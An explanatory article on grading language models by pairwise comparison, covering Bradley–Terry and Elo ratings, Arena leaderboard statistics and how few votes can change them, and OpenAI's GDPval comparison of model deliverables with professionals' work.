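# Pairwise preference comparisons and win rates against professional work

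## Why is open-ended work graded by comparing two answers?

In pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two pieces of work for the same task and decides which is better or calls a tie. Psychologists have used this method for about a century. AI developers and independent testers now use it to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots, on work that has no single right answer, such as a chat reply, a legal memo or a slide deck. They combine many verdicts and publish the result as a leaderboard rating or a win rate.

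One task of this kind comes from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in 2025. Its full text appears in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a version of the collection by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The task is to act as the sound technician for a five-member touring band and draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram sent to each venue before the band sets up. The two main singers listen through earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones has to split between the earpieces and the venue's sound desk. The drummer also sings, but without earpieces, and wants a wedge (a floor loudspeaker that faces the performer) at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player wants a microphone for banter and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs a DI box, a small adapter that connects an instrument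 to the desk. The deliverable, or finished work product, must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for all this equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs across the top.

A grader can check parts of the drawing, such as whether the accordion has its DI box and whether the wedge numbers run counterclockwise from stage right. But a great many different drawings would pass every such check, and a crew with an hour to set up would still much prefer some of them to others. The brief also appears to put the drum kit "center down stage", close to the audience, where few bands put their drums, so a technician has to decide whether the client meant it. An answer key would have to settle that question, as well as how much a crowded layout matters compared with a missing label. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval*, the paper behind the collection,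 that expert graders often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness.

### Scores, rubrics and comparisons

The most familiar way to grade open-ended work is an absolute score, say seven out of ten. Graders need to see only one piece of work, but they also need a settled, shared idea of what a seven looks like, and their ideas often differ. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One annotator gave the extreme marks of 1 or 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%.

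A rubric replaces the overall number with a list of criteria that a single piece of work passes or fails. For the stage plot, one line might award a point for a DI box on the accordion and another for landscape layout. The grader has a narrower job, and anyone can later see where the points came from. Most of the difficulty shifts to the rubric's writer, who must say in advance everything that makes a stage plot good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rubric can leave out the qualities that experienced people recognise but find hard to list. GDPval's task writers did produce rubrics, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), but the project's headline results are based on comparisons.

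A grader comparing two answers does not score them or follow a checklist, so the judgment can take in everything at once, including things nobody thought to write down. But the grader must study two deliverables instead of one, and somebody has to supply the second. Comparing long work can be slow. In GDPval's public set of 220 tasks, one comparison took over an hour on average. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, count 4,950 pairs for 100 pieces of work, though they add that about ten comparisons per piece, or 1,000 in all, are usually enough to build a scale.

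### What comparison buys

The main argument for comparing two answers is that people judge differences more consistently than they assign numbers. For example, Jones and Davies write that people vary when they estimate how heavy one object is but agree on which of two objects is heavier.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the idea in seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numbers into orderings so they could count both groups' mistakes in the same way. For distances between cities, workers who gave numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, while those who compared pairs got it wrong 17% of the time. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. The gap was much smaller for counting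 spelling mistakes (46% and 40%), but workers who compared pairs finished that whole task in a median of 144 seconds, compared with 525 for those who gave numbers.

This result is slightly odd, because two scores should show which item is better and also by how much. The experiments suggest that people don't compare items by privately scoring each one and then subtracting. Still, an accurate score can carry more information than a comparison, because a mark out of 100 has about a hundred possible values and a comparison without ties has two. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparison only where its error rate is low enough to make up for the lost information, and they suggest checking this with a small trial on items with known answers.

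Professional work has no known answers to check grades against, so Yang and colleagues had an AI model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Then 51 practising lawyers graded the responses, using a rubric for some tasks and comparisons for others. Lawyers who compared two responses chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level response scored better only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Responses from different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 with a rubric.

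I would not put the whole gap down to better judgment, however.

The higher-level responses also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 pairs with the lengths reversed and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' edge over chance was associated with length. This doesn't prove bias, because a longer legal answer may be more thorough, but a lawyer who picks between two memos in under two minutes may well be relying on cues like length.

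The psychology behind the method has critics too. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) objects that advocates in education quote the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgments are comparisons but omit his view that those judgments are "little better than ordinal". Early experiments also used specimens that a person could take in almost immediately. A reader of two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may judge each against a private standard instead. A rival explanation is that the method works because it pools many judgments quickly. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* cites work by Benton and Gallacher, who turned ordinary exam marks into artificial comparisons and found that the resulting scores predicted performance as well as real comparisons did. The claim that people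 are naturally good at comparing is therefore less convincing for an hour-long inspection of two spreadsheets than for circles or handwriting.

Comparing two answers is practical because graders don't need to agree on a scale. A harsh grader and a lenient one can give the same answer a four and an eight, yet still agree on which of two answers is better. This matters most when the graders don't know each other and have no shared training.

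Comparison also has no fixed ceiling. An exam can't distinguish between models that all score 100%, but in a comparison the tester can always bring in a stronger opponent. Patwardhan and colleagues compared models with human experts, but noted that they could later replace the experts with increasingly strong models.

### From handwriting to chatbots

The theory goes back to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, who wanted to measure qualities that instruments can't. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, gives the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings as examples. Thurstone noticed that an observer who compares the same pair more than once does not always choose the same one, and he used that inconsistency to measure how far apart the two are. Two specimens are far apart in perceived excellence if observers prefer one of them 99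 times in 100, and close together if they prefer it only 55 times in 100. Thurstone acknowledged that the resulting scale was "at best an artificial construct".

Education researchers later applied the method to exams, asking senior examiners to compare scripts from different papers to find out whether standards had shifted. AI developers then adopted it to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers, and developers turn those choices into a reward signal that steers the model towards answers people prefer. The AI company Anthropic built one dataset for this training with 338,704 conversations from 143 people.

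Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turned the same kind of choice into a public ranking. University researchers began collecting votes on the site in April 2023. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked only which answer was better because they could not expect a large crowd to apply one grading rubric consistently. By January 2024 they had around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million.

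### Two designs and three terms

An arena is a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side, and can continue the conversation until one model seems better. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, "tie", or "both are bad", and only afterward does the site reveal the models' names. Visitors choose the tasks, and nobody checks whether they know the subject. Other researchers have since extended the format to longer work, such as the complete data-analysis reports that users vote on in *DSArena* (2026).

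GDPval compares a model's deliverable with one from the professional who wrote the task. Other experts from the same occupation judge the two without knowing which is which. The tasks are fixed and the graders know the work, but each judgment costs far more to collect than a click on a preferred answer.

A benchmark can use GDPval's tasks without comparing models' work to professionals' work. Artificial Analysis uses these tasks but derives its ratings from blind comparisons and fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led that table in late 2026 with 1866 points. That score measures its lead over other models, but not how often a professional would have beaten it.

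The baseline is the fixed opponent, which can be a model or a professional. Suppose a model completes ten tasks, and experts compare each deliverable with a professional's. They prefer the model's work four times, prefer the professional's four times, and call two ties. The model's win rate is 40%, because ties do not count as wins. Its wins-or-ties rate, the share of comparisons in which its work is better than or as good as the professional's, is 60%. The professional's wins-or-ties rate is also 60%, so a rate above 50% does not by itself show that either side is ahead. If the baseline were a weak model instead, the same ten deliverables might win nine times.

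### Better is not the same as good enough

Win rates don't show whether either deliverable was fit to use. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, notes that being better is not always the same as being good. For example, a band's technician might accept only stage plots that score seven or higher. A plot that scores four and beats a three earns the same win as a nine that beats an eight, but the technician would have to redraw the four.

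Arena's "both are bad" button records some of what a comparison leaves out, which is whether either answer was good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes rejected both answers, and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that users judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when users cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Users had become harder to satisfy but still agreed as often on which model was better. Comparisons stayed steady because they don't depend on how high users' standards are, so a win rate can't show whether the work met those standards.

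This matters for AI risk because people read such scores as signs of how much work AI can do unsupervised. OpenAI announced GDPval with the finding that the best models were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts", then discussed the future of jobs. The announcement also said that the tasks came with clear instructions and allowed one attempt, and that the speed and cost figures left out the human oversight that real workplaces need. A company or government that overlooks those caveats may give AI systems more autonomy than anyone has tested. The experts whose verdicts produced GDPval's win rates had the finished work in front of them and spent over an hour, on average, checking it.

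## How do individual votes become a rating?

Arena (2026) reports that its text leaderboard had 3,086,586 votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, for an average of about 34 votes per pair. The votes are spread very unevenly, and many pairs have none because Arena retired one model before the other came out.

A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so a rating has to estimate the model's strength and its opponents' strength together. Arena does this with a Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

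### One score per model

Suppose that each AI model i has a fixed strength, b_i. The quality a voter sees in any one answer is that strength plus a random error, because prompts, answers and voters all vary. The voter picks whichever answer seems better, so model i wins unless the errors favour model j by more than b_i − b_j. Thurstone assumed that such errors follow a bell curve. Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve instead, which has almost the same shape but a simpler formula:

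P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of a win, P / (1 − P), equal exp(b_i − b_j). If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 6 to 1, even if nobody compared A with C. This lets a leaderboard rank models without comparing every pair directly. The method's strongest assumption is that every model can be placed on a single scale, so it can't represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

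The strengths themselves come from the votes. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each recorded vote: P if i won and 1 − P if j won. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. In practice people add up logarithms instead, which has its maximum in the same place:

log L = Σ [ y log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(i beats j)) ]

Here y is 1 if i won the vote and 0 if j did, and the sum runs over all votes. The best-fitting strengths maximize this sum. With these strengths, each model's actual wins equal the number the formula predicts against the opponents it faced. A model with many wins over strong opponents therefore needs a much higher score than one with the same number of wins over weak opponents.

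The fit fails if a model wins every vote, because its score would be infinite. It also fails if two groups of models are never compared with each other, because the votes then don't determine the gap between the groups.

### The 400-point scale

Leaderboards rarely print b. They stretch it to the scale that chess players use, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds:

R = (400 / ln 10) × b + constant, or about 173.7 × b + constant

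P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j) / 400))

Multiplying odds now means adding points. Odds of 2 to 1 are worth 120 points and odds of 3 to 1 are worth 191 points, so A leads C by 311. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 70 points.

| Lead in points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
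| 400 | 90.9% |

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction. Somebody therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale, usually by fixing the score of one model, called the anchor. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that Arena fixed the score of an open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114. They set the same model at zero in their own calculations, which did not affect the ranking.

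A score means very little without its leaderboard. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall text ranking with 1,527 points. The same score put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 15th in the site's ranking for software and IT questions. The example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboards, uses an earlier set of votes and puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124. The difference between 1,124 and 1,527 doesn't measure progress, because the example doesn't anchor its scores to a fixed reference point.

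### Why arenas stopped using Elo

People often call these scores Elo ratings, but the system that Arpad Elo designed for chess works differently. It changes both players' ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the winning chance from the formula above. K sets how much one game can change a rating.

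A problem with Elo ratings is that they depend on the order of the games. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000, with K at 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the slight favourite, with an expected result of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second game. A finishes on 998.5 and B on 1,001.5. If B had won first, the final ratings would be swapped. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the two models equal scores in either order.

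Arena used Elo's system when it opened in 2023, and Chiang and colleagues found that the ratings fluctuated considerably. A large K puts more weight on recent votes, while a small K keeps a new model from rising quickly. As a workaround, they shuffled the votes 1,000 times and recalculated the ratings for each order. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, they switched to calculating the ratings from all votes at once. This was possible because Arena had the entire record in one place and a released model usually stays the same, whereas chess needs running updates because players improve and games take place all over the world. The average ratings and the order of the models hardly changed, but the error margins, which had been too wide, became more accurate.

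However, companies can change a hosted model without notice, and Arena had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. When the team separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies that users would prefer the March version 57% of the time. The comparison was imperfect because the March version had left the site before many newer opponents arrived, and the mix of users might have changed since. The team brought the March version back, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

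### How precise is a rating?

Winning 60 of 100 votes is barely enough to show that one model is better than another, and not enough to show by how much. The standard error of the 60% win share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 50.4% to 69.6%, which corresponds to a gap of about 3 to 144 rating points.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. For evenly matched models it is roughly 681 / √n points, or 68 points for 100 votes, 22 for 1,000 and 7 for 10,000. Arena's published margins are close to these estimates. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with 4,255 votes and a margin of 10 points, compared with 10.4 from the formula. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes and a margin of 3, compared with 2.3 from the formula.

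With hundreds of models, the scores depend on one another, which makes their intervals harder to calculate. Arena used to calculate them by bootstrapping. Many times over, it drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitted every score. The spread of a model's scores across those fits gave its interval. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a direct formula replaced bootstrapping in July 2025 and gave very similar intervals with far less computing. In the Arena-Rank example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a variance of 10.85. The square root is 3.29, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.5 points.

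Such intervals cover only the random variation in which votes were collected, so a bias shared by every voter would not widen them.

### Which votes go into the fit?

A vote gives more information when the two sides are closely matched. The information is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.083, about a third as much, when one side leads by 400 points. To use votes efficiently, Chiang and colleagues designed Arena's sampling to choose pairs that would make the ranking settle sooner, rather than drawing all pairs equally often.

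Arena samples models unevenly, so established models collect far more votes than new ones. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to battles from more common matchups so that these don't dominate the fit. This weighting also widens the intervals and produces more ties in the ranking.

Arena also throws out some votes. It keeps a limited number of copies of any prompt that many people submit word for word, which removes about 10% of all votes. It drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which are under 4% of the total. In September 2025, it began excluding users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

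In March 2026, Arena began interrupting 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats with a battle between two randomly chosen models, and in May it added those votes to its leaderboards. The new votes covered longer and harder prompts, but they also had two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as it does for style, to estimate these effects separately from the models' strengths. The published scores are therefore estimates of model strength after such corrections, and they can differ from a plain count of the votes.

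### Reading the current scores

These were some of the leading scores on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of November 2026, with the gaps converted into winning chances:

| Model | Company | Score | Votes | Chance that Gemini 4 Carbon wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
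| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1,488 ± 4 | 45,111 | 55.6% |

Kimi K3 was 22nd. The gap in ratings means the first-place model would win 56 votes in 100 against it, instead of the 50 expected between equally rated models. A user who tried both for an afternoon would probably not notice the difference.

When scores are this close, a very small change can alter a model's rank. In the previous week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503 points. A week later it was eighth with 1,502.

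Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's place. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537. No other interval lies entirely above it, and three extend above 1,517, so its range is first to fourth. The top of Claude Opus 5.5's interval is 1,513, and two models' intervals lie entirely above that, so its best possible rank is third.

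Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. By that rule Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 tie, because both could be third or fourth. Yet their score intervals don't overlap, and the 20-point gap between their scores is larger than the combined error of about 12 points. The rule is cautious, so the two scores and their margins are a better guide to whether one particular model beats another.

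### What should a tie count for?

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so Arena usually counts each one as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues describe a version in which every decisive vote enters the fit twice, while a tie enters once as a win and once as a loss. Ties therefore pull the two models' scores together.

The way ties are counted can change a rating a great deal. Suppose A wins 40 votes against B, ties 40 and loses 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 60 out of 100 and a lead of 70 rating points. Leaving out the ties gives A 40 out of 60 and a lead of 120 points.

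Counting a tie as half a win also changes what a winning chance means. The 52.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon against Claude Opus 5.5 includes half the ties. If users called a tie 35% of the time, they would prefer Gemini in about 35% of comparisons, well under half, and Claude in about 30%.

Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if a tie suggests that two models are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Arena votes that covered general chat (106,000 battles), web search (24,000) and questions about images (30,000). Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and a running version of Bradley–Terry, then repeated it without updating after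 ties.

Ignoring ties when updating ratings made the systems' predictions slightly more accurate, even though they still had to predict ties as well as wins. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. On the search questions, for example, Bradley–Terry went from 46.3% correct to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so the improvement did not come simply from using fewer votes. All four systems updated ratings one vote at a time, so the result may not apply to a leaderboard that fits every vote at once.

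Their second test gives more insight into what a tie means. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that ties were slightly rarer when the gap was among the widest 10%. It makes sense that ties are more common on easy, objective prompts, because any decent model can name the capital of France, and a voter who sees the same correct answer twice has no reason to prefer one.

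So a tie often reflects the question rather than how the models compare. If users ask many easy questions, counting each tie as half a win will push the scores closer together, and strong models will look more alike than they would on harder work. The evidence for this comes from one AI model's ratings of the prompts, and most ratings between the extremes showed no clear effect. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the narrow gaps at the top of a chat leaderboard.

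### When two votes decide first place

Intervals show how far a score might move with a different random set of votes. Huang and colleagues applied a harsher test by asking how few votes someone could delete to change the leader.

Testing every combination of votes is impractical, because a set of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs and far more groups of three or four. The researchers instead used a shortcut from statistics. They gave each vote a weight of 1 and used calculus to estimate how much the gap between two models' scores would change if that weight fell to 0. Starting with the models whose scores were closest, they sorted the votes by this estimate, deleted the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to check whether the order had changed. Because they refitted the scores, every reversal they report is real, although the shortcut can miss others. On about 50,000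 votes, the check took under three minutes on a personal computer.

In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes (0.003%) moved first place from the January 2024 preview version of GPT-4 to the November 2023 one. Deleting three changed the top five.

Both deleted votes were losses by the November version, to models that ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes have an unusually large effect on the fit because a loss to a very weak opponent falls almost a whole win short of the prediction, compared with half a win for a loss to an equal opponent. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used to inspect the answers, also judged both votes untypical of what users would prefer.

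The researchers searched for the votes whose deletion would most affect the ranking. Deleting two votes at random would almost never flip a leaderboard. The two GPT-4 versions were practically level to begin with, and a reader who checked the margins would not have put much trust in their order. But even in some arenas where the intervals showed a single clear leader, deleting a small share of votes was enough to take away that status.

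The tiny percentages also depend on the denominator. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points on 4,255 votes. Ignoring Arena's weighting, deleting one of its wins over an equal opponent would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so erasing the lead would take about 86 such deletions. That is 2% of the model's own votes but 0.003% of the three million on the whole leaderboard.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other arenas, on comparisons judged by AI models, and on two sports:

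| Data | Judge | Results deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
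| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The weakness appears wherever the top competitors are close. The basketball result shows that it isn't limited to AI or to careless voters, since points decide a basketball game and no one votes on the winner.

MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn than those of the public arenas. MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, and its human judges were experts. The researchers think both features helped. Expert judging can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly hard to overturn when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compares only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, were further apart than two versions of the same model are likely to be. Huang and colleagues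 found more generally that wider gaps made rankings harder to overturn.

They suggest that arenas ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that can't separate good models, and send specialised questions to people who know the subject. Arena tried something close to the second idea in November 2025, when it added a leaderboard that uses only the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts. It reports that the models' scores are further apart there.

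## How does GDPval compare models with professionals, and what has it found?

GDPval compares models' work with professionals' work, whereas Arena's ratings compare models only with each other. GDPval's results therefore depend on which jobs OpenAI chose, which professionals did the work, and who judged it.

### Choosing the jobs

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Together, these sectors make up about three-quarters of the economy. The researchers then picked the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, except retail, where they picked four. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined total of about $3 trillion a year.

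To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task on the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation as either physical work or digital or knowledge work. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were labeled digital, with more weight for frequent and important tasks. Because there were only two labels, a lot of talking counted as digital. Registered nurses qualified with 81%. Counter and rental clerks qualified with 64%, partly because GPT-4o labeled explaining rental fees and answering the telephone as digital.

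GDPval doesn't test those conversations, however. Its tasks cover work that one person can do at a computer and hand over as a file. They exclude physical work, communication with other people, proprietary software, and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. The public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the government's database, but only 208 (14%) of its 1,470 more specific tasks.

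GDPval has the same number of tasks for each of its 44 occupations and doesn't weight the occupations by economic value, even though general and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion. A 50% win rate therefore doesn't mean that a model beats professionals at half of the economy's work, or even at half of the work in these occupations.

### Writing the tasks

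OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and about one in ten passed. Most recruits were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They earned at least $40 an hour, and their pay did not depend on how the models performed.

Each expert wrote requests based on their own work, attached any files needed, and supplied a finished deliverable. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of the 44 occupations. About two-thirds of the tasks require at least one reference file.

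OpenAI's models first screened each draft task for problems, such as appearing to take only five minutes. A human generalist then checked that the task met the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation checked that another professional could complete it with the information provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer to revise the task until it met the project's standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Graders later judged the instructions well specified for 89% of the tasks.

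Patwardhan and colleagues write that a task takes a professional seven hours on average, but their table gives an average of 9.5 hours for the public tasks. A few very long tasks pull that average up, so the public tasks' median of five hours is more useful. A quarter of the public tasks take under two and a half hours, and the longest takes 100. In the full set, the longest takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks. The task writers estimated all of these times, and other professionals checked the estimates.

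For the public subset, OpenAI chose five tasks from each occupation, 220 in total. The paper's win rates all come from these tasks.

### Blind grading

Each grader came from the same occupation as the task writer and received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, including the professional's. The grader ranked the deliverables, marked the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, and wrote a justification. Graders took 109 minutes on average to judge a task for the first time.

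The grading was blind, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised some of the models' work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content, because graders would then have been judging something the model had not produced.

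Graders could also have recognised the professional's work. The researchers timed only each grader's first encounter with a task, which suggests that some graders judged the same task more than once. Those graders would have seen the same professional deliverable each time, alongside different model deliverables.

A grader who recognises a model's work might distrust it, or might be more forgiving because it looks impressive for a machine. Researchers could test for either effect by asking graders which deliverable they think came from a model, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed correctly with the rest.

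### The first results

OpenAI tested four of its own models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5) along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude was particularly strong on visual presentation.

OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, scored 12.5%, o4-mini 29.1%, o3 35.2%, and GPT-5, released in summer 2025, 39.0%. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that performance had "more than doubled" and, beside a chart, that it had "more than tripled". The scores above more than tripled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

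The paper defines these four figures as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work better. However, OpenAI later reported a win rate of 35.5% and a wins-or-ties rate of 38.8% for GPT-5, so the 39.0% almost certainly includes ties.

The models also didn't all run in the same software. OpenAI ran its own models with web search, a tool for running code and a large set of preinstalled software packages. It ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their developers' own apps, which handled files better than their APIs did. This gave each model a fair chance to produce the right kind of file, but it means the scores reflect differences between products as well as models.

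Results varied widely between sectors. The best models came close to professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Results also varied widely between occupations, but each occupation had only five tasks, so one unusual task can change its result a great deal.

Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and they fell steadily as tasks got longer. A long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the final product. But long tasks may also come from different occupations or need different kinds of files, so length may not be the whole cause. The headline score therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a set of mostly two-day projects would probably have given every model a lower score.

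### Why experts rejected the models' work

Patwardhan and colleagues read the graders' justifications and found that most complaints concerned instructions, facts or formatting. They then had a model sort all the justifications into more specific types. The version of the paper that Patwardhan and colleagues prepared for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, includes the results:

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
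|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a requested deliverable | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Left out required content | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Left out required visuals | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Used the wrong format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Made factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Provided unusable files | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Had broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

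All four models failed most often by not following instructions. Gemini and Grok often said they would provide a file but didn't, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. Some of these failures may come from the apps rather than the models, because a model can't provide a spreadsheet if its app can't create one.

Factual errors were much rarer, at 2% to 3% for every model, but the rest of the work wasn't necessarily accurate. These rates include only errors that graders noticed and mentioned when explaining a preference, and a grader who has already rejected a memo for missing half of its sections has little reason to check its figures.

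The table also explains only a minority of the losses. Its percentages are shares of all comparisons, and Claude's add up to about 15%, although Claude lost 52% of its comparisons. Even if every labelled problem belonged to a different loss, about seven in ten of Claude's losses would have no label. The same is true of GPT-5. Some justifications were too unclear to classify, according to the first version of the paper. In other cases, the model may have made no particular mistake, and the professional's work was just better. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

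### How the paper changed

In the first version, from October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the professionals in "just over half the tasks". The best score in both versions was 47.6%, so they changed the wording to "just under half" in the ICLR version.

The explanation of why models lost changed more. In the first version, GPT-5 excelled at accuracy, which included following instructions and doing calculations correctly. It had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they didn't follow instructions. In the ICLR version, GPT-5's strength is following instructions, and the researchers say that both it and Claude did this better than Gemini and Grok.

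The new table doesn't fully support the revised description either. The four instruction problems add up to 8.5% for Claude and 10.0% for GPT-5, so Claude seems to have followed instructions slightly better. GPT-5 also had more problems with instructions than with formatting (5.9%). The two versions appear to use the same data, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers grouped the justifications. Gemini and Grok are far enough from the other two models that regrouping wouldn't close the gap, but the ranking of Claude and GPT-5 could change.

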